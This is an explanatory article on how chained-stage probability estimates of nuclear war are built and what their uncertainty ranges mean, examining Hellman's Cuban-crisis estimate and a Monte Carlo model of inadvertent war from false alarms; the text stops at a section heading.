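# Estimates of nuclear war and engineered pandemics built by multiplying stage probabilities: where their uncertainty ranges come from

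## What a chained estimate is and what its range can mean

A chained-stage estimate is a probability of catastrophe that an analyst calculates by splitting the catastrophe into successive steps, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. Analysts have built such estimates for nuclear war, pandemics that begin with an engineered pathogen and, more recently, catastrophes involving AI systems. These events have no agreed record of past cases, so analysts cannot count how often they happen.

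Most authors report a range as well as, or instead of, a single number. The meaning of a range depends on how its author produced it, so two ranges with the same end points can mean quite different things.

### The chain rule

The multiplication rests on a theorem of probability, the chain rule. For three events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for reactor safety analysts in the United States, gives the rule in this form and extends it to any number of events. "P(B given A)" is the probability of B once A has occurred. Each factor is a stage probability, which is the probability that a step occurs given that all earlier steps have occurred.

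Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year of a serious crisis between two nuclear powers. If a crisis comes, there is a 20% chance that their forces start fighting. If they fight, there is a 25% chance that one side uses a nuclear weapon. The probability of nuclear use by this route is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year.

The rule is always true, so any error comes from the inputs. One easy mistake is to use the chance of nuclear use in an ordinary year for the last stage, instead of the chance in a year when two nuclear powers are already at war. If the ordinary figure were 1%, the product would drop from 0.5% to 0.02%, twenty-five times too low. The two figures are equal only if the events are independent, which Vesely and colleagues define strictly to mean that whether one event occurs has no influence on whether the other does. The steps towards a war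 are hardly independent in this sense.

A chain also covers only one route. A nuclear war might instead start from a false alarm with no prior crisis, and the probability of that route must be added. The product for a single chain is therefore at best a lower bound on the total probability of nuclear war.

### Where the method comes from

In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, where reactors made plutonium for American weapons, circulated a memorandum titled "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster". As Bartel (2016) describes it in *WASH-1400*, a history of reactor risk assessment, the memorandum treated a disaster as the end of a "chain of events", each a small malfunction or mistake, and proposed studying the links separately and then combining the results. Eight months later General Electric concluded that it could not get realistic probabilities this way.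 Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, and knowledge of the reactors and of statistics was split between its engineers and its statisticians.

A better tool, the fault tree, came from the missile programmes. It is a diagram that joins contributing events by AND and OR, and is used to calculate the probability of a final failure. Boyer (2018), in an overview for NASA, credits it to Boeing and Bell Labs, whose engineers used it on launch systems for nuclear weapons. NASA tried similar calculations early in the Apollo programme. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back came out unacceptably low, and the agency gave up quantified risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

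The first full-scale application was to nuclear reactors. Nuclear News (2021) recounts that Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, proposed in 1972 to calculate the probabilities of countless chains of component failure and aggregate them. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its summary explains that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured" because the United States had only about 50 commercial plants and had not yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity. The approach is now called probabilistic risk assessment.

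A chained estimate can give a probability for an event that has never happened because the early steps leading to it may have happened many times. Hellman illustrates this in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* with the Concorde crash of July 2000. A tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. No Concorde had crashed before, but Concorde tyres had been failing at ten to a hundred times the rate of the subsonic fleet, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Analysts could have used figures from subsonic airliners and supersonic military jets to estimate the probabilities of the fire and the crash.

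Hellman wants to treat nuclear deterrence the same way, using past crises as the record of the early steps and war games as a stand-in for the late ones. The analogy is much looser here, because leaking fuel burns in much the same way under any aircraft's wing, while a general who knows he is in a war game may decide differently than he would in a real crisis. Hellman acknowledges that a cooling pump either works or has failed, while crises vary in severity, and that human decisions strongly affect the outcome. The probabilities of the early steps therefore rest on data, and those of the late steps largely on judgement.

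### Annual rates

A probability of nuclear war is meaningful only for a stated period. Most authors therefore use an annual rate, the expected number of events per year. When this rate is small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one event in a year.

If the probability of an event is p in every year, and one year's outcome does not affect the next, the chance of n years in a row without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one event in those years is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the 0.5% from the example above, the probability of at least one war in a century is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Multiplying 0.5% by 100 overstates this probability as 50%, because the product is the expected number of wars, which counts a century with two wars twice.

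| Probability in one year | In ten years | In a hundred years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Small annual probabilities grow quickly over longer periods, and large ones approach the limit of 100%. The physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on an American or European city at 20% a year, which Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, converts to roughly 90% within a decade. The limit also narrows ranges, so a tenfold range of annual probabilities, from 0.1% to 1%, becomes a range of less than sevenfold over a century.

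The formula assumes the same risk every year, but past risk has varied. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the total risk over 66 years of nuclear deterrence. He still uses a constant rate for the future because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

When the annual rate itself is uncertain, the average should be taken over the century probabilities, not the annual ones. For someone who thinks the annual probability is equally likely to be zero or 1%, the probability over a century is either zero or 63%, which averages to about 32%. Averaging the annual rates first, to 0.5%, gives 39%, which is too high because whichever rate is true applies in all hundred years.

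### Four things that go by the name of range

Suppose each stage probability in the invented war estimate could lie anywhere from half its central value to double it: 5% to 20% for the crisis, 10% to 40% for the fighting, and 12.5% to 50% for nuclear use.

One option, endpoint multiplication, is to multiply the three low values together and the three high values together. Here it gives a range of 0.06% to 4% a year. These are the lowest and highest results possible if every input lies within its stated limits.

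Another author might run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each stage from a distribution, multiplies the three values, and repeats this many thousands of times. The 90% range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the products. If the draws are independent, and each stage probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between its limits on a logarithmic scale, that range is 0.16% to 1.6%. With the same inputs as before, the top is now ten times the bottom instead of sixty-four times, because three separate draws seldom all land near their upper limits. Reactor analysts came to prefer this kind of range. In a later set of plant studies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treated the frequency of core damage as a distribution, with a mean, a median and percentiles, reasoning that nobody can calculate it with certainty.

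A range can also be a spread of opinion. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked specialists for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world within ten years. Scouras reports that the 79 answers ran from 0 to 100%, and the most common band, 1 to 9%, contained only 18 of them. This spread measures disagreement among the specialists. If they had all answered 1%, there would have been no spread, even if each of them was very unsure.

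The last kind is a set of scenarios, in which the author works out the result under several sets of assumptions without saying how likely any of them is. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission document describes an analysis of what fraction of core meltdowns would lead to a steam explosion that breaks open the containment building. The answer was practically zero with inputs from a lower range, 1 in 10,000 with inputs from a middle range, and practically one with inputs from an upper range. The analysts warned readers not to take the middle figure as a best estimate.

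Published work does not always make clear which of these it reports. The notes to the charts in the 1975 reactor study give the uncertainty of the accident probabilities as "factors of 1/5 and 5", without stating a percentile or claiming that the factors are limits.

### Which range would serve a cautious decision-maker

Someone who distrusts any single figure for the risk of war may prefer to keep a set of admissible probabilities, meaning all the values that the evidence leaves open, and look for a policy that does tolerably well whichever of them is right. For that purpose, the lowest and highest values in the set have to be the actual limits of what the evidence allows.

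Outer bounds can supply the limits of what is reasonable for the final estimate if the limits on each stage are also the limits of what is reasonable for that stage. Multiplying the ends of three 90% ranges does not give a bound, because any of the stages may lie outside its range. Scenarios can also supply these limits if the list has no important gaps. The steam-explosion scenarios would meet that condition but be of little use, because they leave open almost everything between zero and one. A spread of expert opinion is weaker, because it depends on who was on the panel and whether every answer deserves to be taken seriously. Some respondents to Lugar's question put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 100%, and they were wrong, since no attack occurred in that time.

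The 90% range cannot do the job. A percentile is a cut through a distribution, and some of the distribution lies beyond the cut by construction. In the invented example one simulated result in twenty is above 1.6%, and some come close to 4%. Those are the very results that a cautious person worries about. A person who does accept the simulation has no need of a set in any case. The average of all its results, about 0.63%, is then their probability of war in a year. (It exceeds the central 0.5% because the high results pull the average up.)

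A more practical objection is that the percentiles reflect only the doubts the modeller put in. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report that new rockets have failed significantly more often on early flights than probabilistic risk assessments predicted, because the models typically describe a mature vehicle with its early faults already removed. In 1978 an expert panel under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the reactor study's methods but found that it had underestimated its uncertainties "by a good deal", according to a panel member's account relayed by Bartel. The industry's own research institute thought this too harsh. Its report, summarised in a journal article also titled *WASH-1400* (1981), allowed that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, though not necessarily by much.

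The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes a procedure of Hellman's that comes closest to a deliberate search for an admissible set. He starts from two clearly absurd figures, 1% a day and one in a million a year, and moves each inward by factors of ten until he reaches values he cannot easily rule out. He decides where to stop by intuition, and the National Academies note that the approach has had little testing.

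### Two kinds of dependence

Two stages are dependent when the occurrence of one changes the probability of the other. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that both fail because the same people maintained them badly. Suppose each pump fails once in a hundred runs. Once the first has failed, poor maintenance becomes a likely explanation, so the second is much more likely to fail than one in a hundred. Both pumps therefore fail together more often than once in ten thousand runs, which would be the rate if their failures were independent.

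One example of this mistake dates from the mid-1960s, when a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Errata* to Bartel's history, the lower figure implies that a reactor would run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The Commission did not believe the estimate and attributed the large error to the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause. The chain rule accounts for this kind of dependence if the analyst estimates the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones have occurred.

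Dependence between uncertainties means that the analyst's errors are related, so if one stage probability has been set too low, another probably has been too. For example, if two people weigh themselves on a scale that reads two kilos light, both readings will be too low, even though neither person's weight affects the other's.

In the war example, the shared error might be a belief that leaders stay calm under pressure. An analyst who holds it will choose low probabilities for both the step from crisis to fighting and the step from fighting to nuclear use. If the belief is wrong, both figures will be too low. Careful conditional wording doesn't prevent this, because the analyst can condition every stage correctly and still misjudge the people involved at every stage. A simulation with independent draws doesn't account for the shared error either. The range of 0.16% to 1.6% came from such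 a simulation, so it is too narrow if the three stages share an error of this kind.

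## Multiplying the ends of the ranges: Hellman's estimate of nuclear war

In March 2008, Martin Hellman, an award-winning cryptographer and emeritus professor of electrical engineering at Stanford, published an estimate of the risk of nuclear war that multiplied the probabilities of successive stages. *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* put the risk of full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Hellman wrote in the abstract that he had found no earlier risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He got the lower figure by multiplying the low ends of his input ranges and the higher figure by multiplying the high ends. He also explained each input, so a reader can trace the range back to its source.

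### The four stages

Hellman later explained the reasoning to his students in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). Because he was working alone, he considered only one trigger and divided the path from it into four stages.

| Stage | Low value | High value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis over Cuba | 6% a year | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
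| The event becomes a crisis | 1/3 | 1/3 | One of the three did |
| The crisis leads to nuclear use | 10% | 50% | Remarks by Kennedy and his advisers |
| Nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10% | 50% | Hellman's judgement |
| Product | 0.02% a year | 0.5% a year | |

Over the 78-year life of a child born in the United States, these annual figures become 1.5% and about one in three.

The three initiating events occurred between 1960 and 2010. First, the United States placed missiles in Turkey, and the Soviet Union responded with the deployment that caused the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In the 1980s, President Reagan threatened to restore the naval blockade of Cuba, although lifting it had been part of the bargain that ended the crisis. In the 2000s, the United States planned a missile defence system in Eastern Europe, and in 2008 Russians talked of basing bombers in Cuba in response.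 Only the first of these three events led to a full crisis, which gives a rate of one in three. Hellman considered whether this rate was too high for the future, since governments might have learned from 1962. He decided that the two later events showed how little they had learned, and he treated the two arguments as cancelling out.

The number of initiating events does not affect the result, because it is the numerator of 3/50 and the denominator of 1/3 and cancels when the two are multiplied, leaving 1/50. If Hellman had found six such events, the rate would have been 12% a year and the share leading to a crisis one in six, and the product would still have been 2% a year. The only evidence in the first half of the chain is therefore that one crisis occurred in 50 years.

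The probability that a crisis leads to nuclear use can't be estimated by counting past cases, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon against an enemy who could retaliate with one. Hellman instead collected remarks by officials involved in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, a method he called a crude form of expert elicitation. President Kennedy put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, feared he would not live to see another Saturday night. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, thought the odds were about 1%, and Douglas Dillon, another adviser, recalled in 1987 that he and some colleagues had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Only Kennedy and Bundy gave numbers. Hellman thought the remarks supported a range of 1% to 50%, but he used 10% to 50%.

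The range for the last stage has a different origin, as it is partly a safety margin. During the crisis Kennedy had ordered the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggested to Hellman that by "war" the president meant full-scale nuclear war. If so, the first three stages already give the risk of full-scale war, 0.2% to 1% a year. Hellman still multiplied by a further 10% to 50%, "to avoid being seen as alarmist", which halved the top of the range and cut the bottom to a tenth.

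### What the width of the range leaves out

The top of Hellman's range is 25 times the bottom because the low ends of the stages are multiplied together, as are the high ends, and two stages each have a top five times their bottom. Hellman gave the crisis rate a single value, 2% a year, so it adds nothing to the width of the range, just as if he knew the rate exactly.

Hellman remarked that 1% or 4% "could also be argued", and added that neither would change his conclusion appreciably. By his account, the dispute over missile defence came close to a full crisis in 2008, when an American general told the Senate that Russian bombers in Cuba would cross a red line. Counting that episode as a crisis would make two in 50 years, or 4% a year, and double every figure calculated from that rate.

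Even without any argument over what counts, a single event says little about a rate. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in the *Appendix and Supplement* to their study of inadvertent nuclear war, call the historical information on such crises somewhat limited, with 1962 as the main instance of a sharply raised alert in American strategic forces. The usual way to express the uncertainty is to assume that crises arrive at random at a constant rate, so that the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution, and then to ask which rates fit the record. If the true rate were 0.1% a year, the expected number of crises in 50 years would be 0.05, and the chance of seeing even one would be about 5%. If it were 9.5% a year, the expected number would be about 4.7, and the chance of seeing no more than one would again be 5%. Everything from 0.1% to 9.5% a year is therefore compatible with the record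 at the 90% level. (This is a confidence interval, a list of rates that the record does not contradict, and not a distribution of anyone's belief about the rate.)

Bundy's 1% matters as much at the lower end. Using it makes the bottom of the range 2% × 1% × 10%, or 0.002% a year, a tenth of the figure Hellman published. The top of the range stays the same. The next table shows the whole chain under each change.

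| Inputs | Bottom, a year | Top, a year | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Hellman published them | 0.02% | 0.5% | 25 |
| Crisis rate of 1% to 4% | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Bundy's 1% kept | 0.002% | 0.5% | 250 |
| Crisis rate of 0.1% to 9.5% | 0.001% | 2.4% | about 2,300 |
| Crisis rate of 0.1% to 9.5%, Bundy's 1% kept | 0.0001% | 2.4% | about 23,000 |

Hellman dropped Bundy's figure because Bundy had not known how dangerous his situation was. American destroyers had forced Soviet submarines to the surface with small depth charges, and it became known only in 2002 that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes and that their captains had considered firing them. Soviet troops in Cuba also had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel an invasion. Many of Kennedy's advisers were urging him to invade, with little thought that the troops might have such weapons.

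Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes either, as Hellman points out. If ignorance of them made Bundy's odds too low, it presumably made Kennedy's too low as well, yet Hellman left the top of the range at 50%. The Americans were also unaware of some facts that suggest the risk was lower. The Kremlin had ordered its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons, and on one of the submarines other men calmed the captain down. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, presents the view that such incidents were close calls as one side of an argument and a declassified Defense Department assessment as the other. Hellman's 10% is a defensible judgement about 1962, but the evidence allows lower values, so 0.02% a year isn't a lower bound on the risk.

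Sources disagree about Hellman's 2008 range for nuclear use. In his 2021 chapter, he recalls it as 1% to 50%, but the handout and a news report from the time, *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), both give 10% to 50%. The arithmetic supports the earlier accounts, because a lower value of 1% for this stage, with the other inputs as he describes them, would have made the published lower bound 0.002%.

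Hellman cared less about the exact figures than about a comparison with nuclear power. He took the chance of a catastrophic failure at a modern plant to be less than 0.0001% a year, so in 2008 he told readers that deterrence exposed them to as much risk as 200 to 5,000 plants built around their homes. Keeping Bundy's figure lowers the 200 to 20. Using the lowest crisis rate instead lowers it to 10, and making both changes lowers it to one. His conclusion that the risk is far above what engineers accept therefore survives either change alone, and fails only if two unlikely things are both true. In the handout, though, he overstated the result by describing deterrence as "at least" 1,000 times riskier than living beside a plant, when his own low figure makes it 200 times riskier.

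### Why conditional probabilities do not settle the range

Hellman justifies the calculation in the appendix to his 2008 paper, excerpted in the forum post *Brief Discussion of Asteroid & Nuclear Risk from paper by Hellman*: "Since conditional probabilities were used, they can be multiplied". He is right for single values, by the chain rule.

But the evidence also has to be about the step it is used to estimate, and the remarks from 1962 were mostly about "war". Hellman concedes in a footnote that they might refer to either a conventional war between the superpowers or a full-scale nuclear one. If they refer to conventional war, his chain lacks a step from fighting to nuclear use, and the product is too high. If they refer to full-scale nuclear war, Kennedy's odds already include escalation, so multiplying by a further 10% to 50% counts that step twice and makes the product two to ten times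 too low. Hellman thought the two possibilities tended to balance, but he offered no calculation, and one seems hard to make without knowing which kind of war Kennedy meant.

The chain rule also doesn't determine which values within the ranges belong together. If 10% and 50% were true limits for both judged stages, and the crisis rate were 2%, then 0.02% and 0.5% would be outer bounds however closely the errors in the two stages were related. But the relation between the errors affects how likely the true values are to lie near the ends. Suppose there is one chance in twenty that the true probability of nuclear use is close to 50%, and the same for escalation to full-scale war. The chance that both probabilities are close to 50% is one in 400 if the errors are independent, but one in twenty if a single misjudgement causes both.

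Hellman's two judged ranges both depend on his view of how people behave in crises. He writes that once a major crisis has begun, the main question is how mature the people in charge are, and that his figure for escalation to full-scale war depended more on human behavior in crises than on any detail of 1962. If he misjudged that behavior, both ranges are probably wrong in the same direction, and using conditional probabilities does not correct the error.

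Multiplying the endpoints also does not give a best estimate. Hellman did not choose any of three possible ones: the middle of his range on an ordinary scale (0.26% a year), its middle on a logarithmic scale (0.1%), or the product of the midpoints of the input ranges (0.18%).

### The claim that the result is a lower bound

Hellman calls his range a lower bound on the risk of nuclear war because it covers a single trigger. He left out command-and-control malfunctions, nuclear terrorism and crises in other places.

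This argument holds only for the lower of the two numbers. If the Cuban route contributes at least 0.02% a year, all routes together contribute more than 0.02%. But 0.5% is the most the Cuban route contributes on Hellman's inputs, so the total could be higher or lower. He noted in the paper that 0.5% was within a factor of two of his estimate for all causes, about 1% a year, but the bottom of his range, 0.02%, is one-fiftieth of that estimate.

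Hellman's lower bound also depends on his stage probabilities not being too high. Suppose that crises occur at a rate of 0.5% a year, well within what the record allows, that one in twenty leads to nuclear use, and that one nuclear use in five leads to full-scale war. The Cuban route then contributes 0.005% a year, a quarter of Hellman's lowest figure. The omitted routes together would have to add three times as much for the total to reach his "lower bound". They may well do so, but an analyst would have to estimate them to know.

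One reason to think 2% a year is too high for Cuba is that Hellman picked Cuba because the worst crisis of the nuclear age had happened there. If ten places were equally likely to produce such a crisis, and one crisis occurred among them in 50 years, the best estimate for each place would be 0.2% a year, including the place where it happened. 2% a year is a reasonable rate for a crisis as grave as the one in 1962 happening anywhere in the world. Hellman's 2021 chapter counts the same crisis this way, as the one major crisis in 66 years for the whole world.

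Hellman's handout lists a crisis over Georgia among the further causes that would raise the risk, but the 2% already includes a Georgian crisis on the scale of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The 2% leaves out terrorism, false alarms in quiet times and wars that grow out of lesser crises. So 0.02% is a lower bound only for someone who accepts the 2% and believes that neither judged stage can be below 10%. For anyone else, it is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

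### How Hellman changed the method and the figure

By 2020 Hellman had stopped using the chain to get his main estimate. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, which he wrote for a study that Congress had ordered, he warned that a model with many parameters has many places where error and unconscious bias can enter. James Scouras, the risk analyst discussed above, had persuaded him that a first estimate only needed to be accurate to an order of magnitude. Hellman argued that 10% a year was too high and 0.1% too low, so he estimated 1%.

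In the 2021 chapter, Hellman also merged the initiating events and the crisis into one crisis rate, which lost nothing because the number of initiating events had always cancelled out. He wanted probability distributions from expert elicitation instead of bare intervals. He no longer chose low values, as he had done earlier to avoid looking alarmist. His new range for a major nuclear war from any cause was 0.33% to 3% a year, which overlaps with his 2008 range only between 0.33% and 0.5%.

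Hellman excludes a risk as high as 10% a year because no nuclear war has occurred since the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) calculates that at 10% a year one would expect six nuclear wars in 60 years, and that the chance of seeing none would be one in 400. The absence of war is therefore strong evidence against 10%, but much weaker evidence against 3%, which would give a chance of about one in six.

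Hellman also combines estimates to rule out the lower figure, a risk of 0.1% a year. At that risk, a war would be expected after about a thousand years, and with one major crisis every 66 years, the world would go through fifteen crises in that time. Hellman doubts it would survive so many. In the 2022 report, he puts the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 ends in full-scale war at more than 10%. In 2008, he had estimated the probabilities of two stages by judgment, and multiplying them gave a chance between 1% and 25%.

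Multiplying Hellman's later figures gives a lower risk than the one he concludes. One crisis in 66 years is 1.5% a year, and 10% of that is 0.15% a year, which is barely above the value he excludes and less than half the bottom of his new range. For major crises alone to produce a risk of 1% a year, two in three would have to end in full-scale war. The rest of the risk must come from other causes, which he lists at length without giving probabilities. The argument also still depends on the same single crisis. The lowest rate compatible with one such crisis in 66 years is a little under 0.08% a year, and at that rate a thousand years would bring fewer than one on average, instead of fifteen.

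The ends of the new range come from rounding. Ruling out 0.1% and 10% still leaves every value between them, including 0.2% and 5%. Hellman's narrower limits are roughly the values closer to 1% than to 0.1% or 10% on a logarithmic scale. He reports that most of the roughly 1,000 people he had informally polled agreed that 10% was too high and 0.1% too low, and that William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense with a doctorate in mathematics, accepted the 1% figure. Their agreement shows that many people find the figure reasonable, but they all based their judgments on the same single crisis.

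The 2022 report describes 1% a year as equivalent to the world playing Russian roulette about once every fifteen years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Hellman changed this to about once for every year the war continued. With one bullet in six chambers, that is 17% a year, about fifteen times his peacetime figure. Even at that rate, the probability of three years without a nuclear war would be 58%, so such a period would be only weak evidence against the estimate. Hellman supports the increase by describing the war's dangers but gives no stage probabilities, so a critic cannot tell how much of it comes from more frequent crises and how much from a greater chance that a crisis escalates.

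## Simulating the range: false alarms and inadvertent nuclear war

In 2021 Hellman asked for probability distributions in place of bare intervals. For one route to nuclear war, three researchers had already supplied them. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated how often the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what its leaders believed was a counterattack. They gave the uncertain inputs distributions and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Their preprint gives a median of 0.9% a year and a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%. (They warn that the journal version differs significantly, with many details of the model moved to an online supplement.)

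### From a sensor reading to a launch order

The chain follows the procedure of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missiles. When one sensor system detects a possible attack, operators hold a missile display conference to investigate. If a second system seems to confirm the attack, NORAD calls a threat assessment conference. If its officers are highly confident the threat is real, they escalate to a missile attack conference and brief the president. The president must then decide whether to launch, and must do so before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response.

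| Step | What it takes | Known record |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display conference | One sensor system reports an attack | 43 to 255 a year in the United States, 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conference | A second system agrees | None in four of those years, two in each of the other three |
| Missile attack conference | Officers have high confidence | None known in the United States, one rough equivalent in Russia |
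| Launch | Leaders decide not to wait | Never |

In the Russian case, in 1995, a Norwegian scientific rocket looked at first like a missile from an American submarine, and Russian leaders decided not to respond. Russia has published no alarm counts, so Barrett and colleagues assumed that its warning system works much like the American one and produces alarms at the same rate.

They also assumed that in calm times both countries wait for satellites and radar to agree, but that in a crisis an alarm from either system alone becomes serious if operators cannot explain it before leaders have to decide. This part of the model builds on Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, who had estimated the probability of such an unresolved alarm during a crisis but not the probability of a crisis. Their result was therefore a stage probability, not an annual risk of war.

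The number of alarms that remain unresolved depends on the time available. If operators need y minutes on average to explain an alarm, and the times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). In the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, the most likely value of y is 3.5 minutes. Russian leaders would most likely have 16 minutes to decide about an apparent attack with intercontinental missiles, and about 1% of alarms would still be unresolved by then. An apparent launch from a submarine near the coast would leave them practically no time, so almost every alarm of that type would be unresolved when they had to decide.

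To get from alarms to wars, Barrett and colleagues treated each type of alarm as arriving at random at a constant rate. If alarms arrive at a rate of two a year and one in ten meets some condition, the alarms that meet it arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year. So wherever the fault tree has an AND, the rate is multiplied by a conditional probability, and wherever it has an OR, the rates of the alternatives are added:

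rate of war = launches in calm periods + launches in crises

Each term is the rate of alarms in that kind of period times the probability of promotion and the probability of launch. Besides ordinary false alarms, the tree includes nuclear terrorist attacks that look like a missile strike by the other country.

Barrett and colleagues took the rate of crises from Hellman and gave it a triangular distribution with a minimum of zero, a peak at 2% a year (his one crisis in 50 years) and a maximum of 6% (his three possible events). The middle 90% of this distribution runs from 0.8% to 4.9%, much narrower than the 0.1% to 9.5% consistent with a single crisis in 50 years. They assumed a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days, based on two measures of the length of the Cuban missile crisis. Multiplying the average rate by the average length gives about 14 hours of crisis a year, or 0.16% of the time.

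The simulation draws its alarm rates at random from the annual counts for 1977 to 1983. This is reasonable for missile display conferences, which averaged 143 a year. Their counts went outside the range of about 120 to 170 that a constant rate would nearly always produce, so the rate itself must have changed. The method is less reasonable for threat assessment conferences, where the simulation uses a rate of either zero or two a year, because a year without one doesn't mean the rate was zero. At a steady average of six in seven years, about 42% of years would have none by chance.

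### A probability for something that has never happened

Nobody has launched nuclear missiles in response to a false alarm, so there is no frequency to use for the last stage. Barrett and colleagues used Bayes' theorem instead. They began by treating every probability p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If the event has probability p on each occasion, the chance of not seeing it in n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the new distribution is proportional to that chance. The area under the curve (1 − p)ⁿ is 1/(n + 1), and the area under a probability distribution must be one, so the distribution is:

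f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

Its mean is 1/(n + 2). The table gives the mean and the 90% range for several values of n.

| Occasions without the event | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% to 95% |
| 1 | 33% | 2.5% to 78% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.5% to 24% |
| 63 | 1.5% | 0.08% to 4.6% |

For a launch in a calm period, the appendix by Barrett and colleagues counts one occasion, the Norwegian rocket. The distribution is then 2(1 − p), a straight line falling from 2 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1, with a mean of one third. For a launch in a crisis, the appendix counts none, so the starting assumption is unchanged, with a mean of one half.

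One third is a very high probability that a leader would start a nuclear war over a false alarm in peacetime, and it comes mostly from the starting assumption. Treating all values as equally likely gives a mean of one half before any evidence, and a single refusal lowers it only to one third. An analyst who began with a mean of 5%, as if 18 leaders had already refused, would end at 4.8% after the Norwegian rocket, and the peacetime part of the estimated risk would be about a seventh as large. Barrett and colleagues say that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious at this stage, and that the formula is better suited to giving a range than a best estimate.

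They used the same formula for the probability that an alarm is promoted to a missile attack conference, with n as the number of threat assessment conferences so far. But they classed the 1995 incident as roughly a missile attack conference, which would make it a promotion. With one promotion in n occasions, the mean is 2/(n + 2), twice what their formula gives.

The estimate for the terrorist route rests on even less evidence. It multiplies the annual rate of attacks, taken from Senator Lugar's survey, by three probabilities: that the attack is in the United States or Russia, that it resembles a missile strike, and that officers promote the alarm. In their appendix, Barrett and colleagues let each probability fall anywhere from 0 to 1 and call these choices somewhat arbitrary. The product of the three has a mean of one in eight. If the analysts had split one stage into two and given both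 the same range, the mean would have dropped to one in sixteen with no new evidence about terrorism.

### What the simulation produced

The simulation drew 10,000 samples using Latin hypercube sampling. The software cuts each input's distribution into 10,000 slices of equal probability, takes one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. This covers each distribution more evenly than plain random sampling, so the result depends less on chance.

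Hellman's method of multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together would give a useless range with these inputs. Several inputs can be zero, so the lowest product is zero. The highest is four wars a year, from four threat assessment conferences a year in the two countries, all promoted and all followed by a launch. The width of the published range therefore depends on the shapes of the distributions and on drawing from them independently.

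Barrett and colleagues ran the model under two assumptions. In their main case, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time. In the alternative, leaders would launch only during a crisis. Hellman had assumed roughly the same, as had Wallace, Crissey and Sennott.

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% a year | 1% a year |
| Median | 0.9% a year | 0.3% a year |
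| Bottom of the 90% range | 0.02% a year | 0.001% a year |
| Top of the 90% range | 7% a year | 5% a year |
| Top divided by bottom | 350 | 5,000 |

Excluding launches in calm periods lowers the top of the range by less than a third but the bottom by a factor of twenty. The full total adds the contributions from calm periods and crises, so it is small only if both are small, which seldom happens when the inputs are independent. Once the calm-period branch is removed, one low draw for the rate of crises is enough to make the product small.

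Neither range includes the uncertainty about which assumption is right. An analyst who considers the two assumptions equally likely can average the means to get 1.5% a year, but she can't get a combined 90% range by averaging the ends of the two ranges. She has to pool the simulated results from both cases and calculate new percentiles. The 0.02% figure assumes that leaders might launch on a false alarm in peacetime, so anyone who treats it as the lowest credible risk has accepted that assumption, perhaps without noticing.

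Barrett and colleagues ranked the sampled values of each input and compared them with the ranks of the output to find which inputs most influenced the result. The main ones were the decision times, the number of threat assessment conferences, the share of alarms that look like intercontinental rather than submarine missiles, and the probability that leaders launch. The share of alarms could be anything from 0 to 1, and the launch probabilities are based on one incident or none. Much of the range's width therefore reflects what the modellers did not know.

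### Which inputs move together

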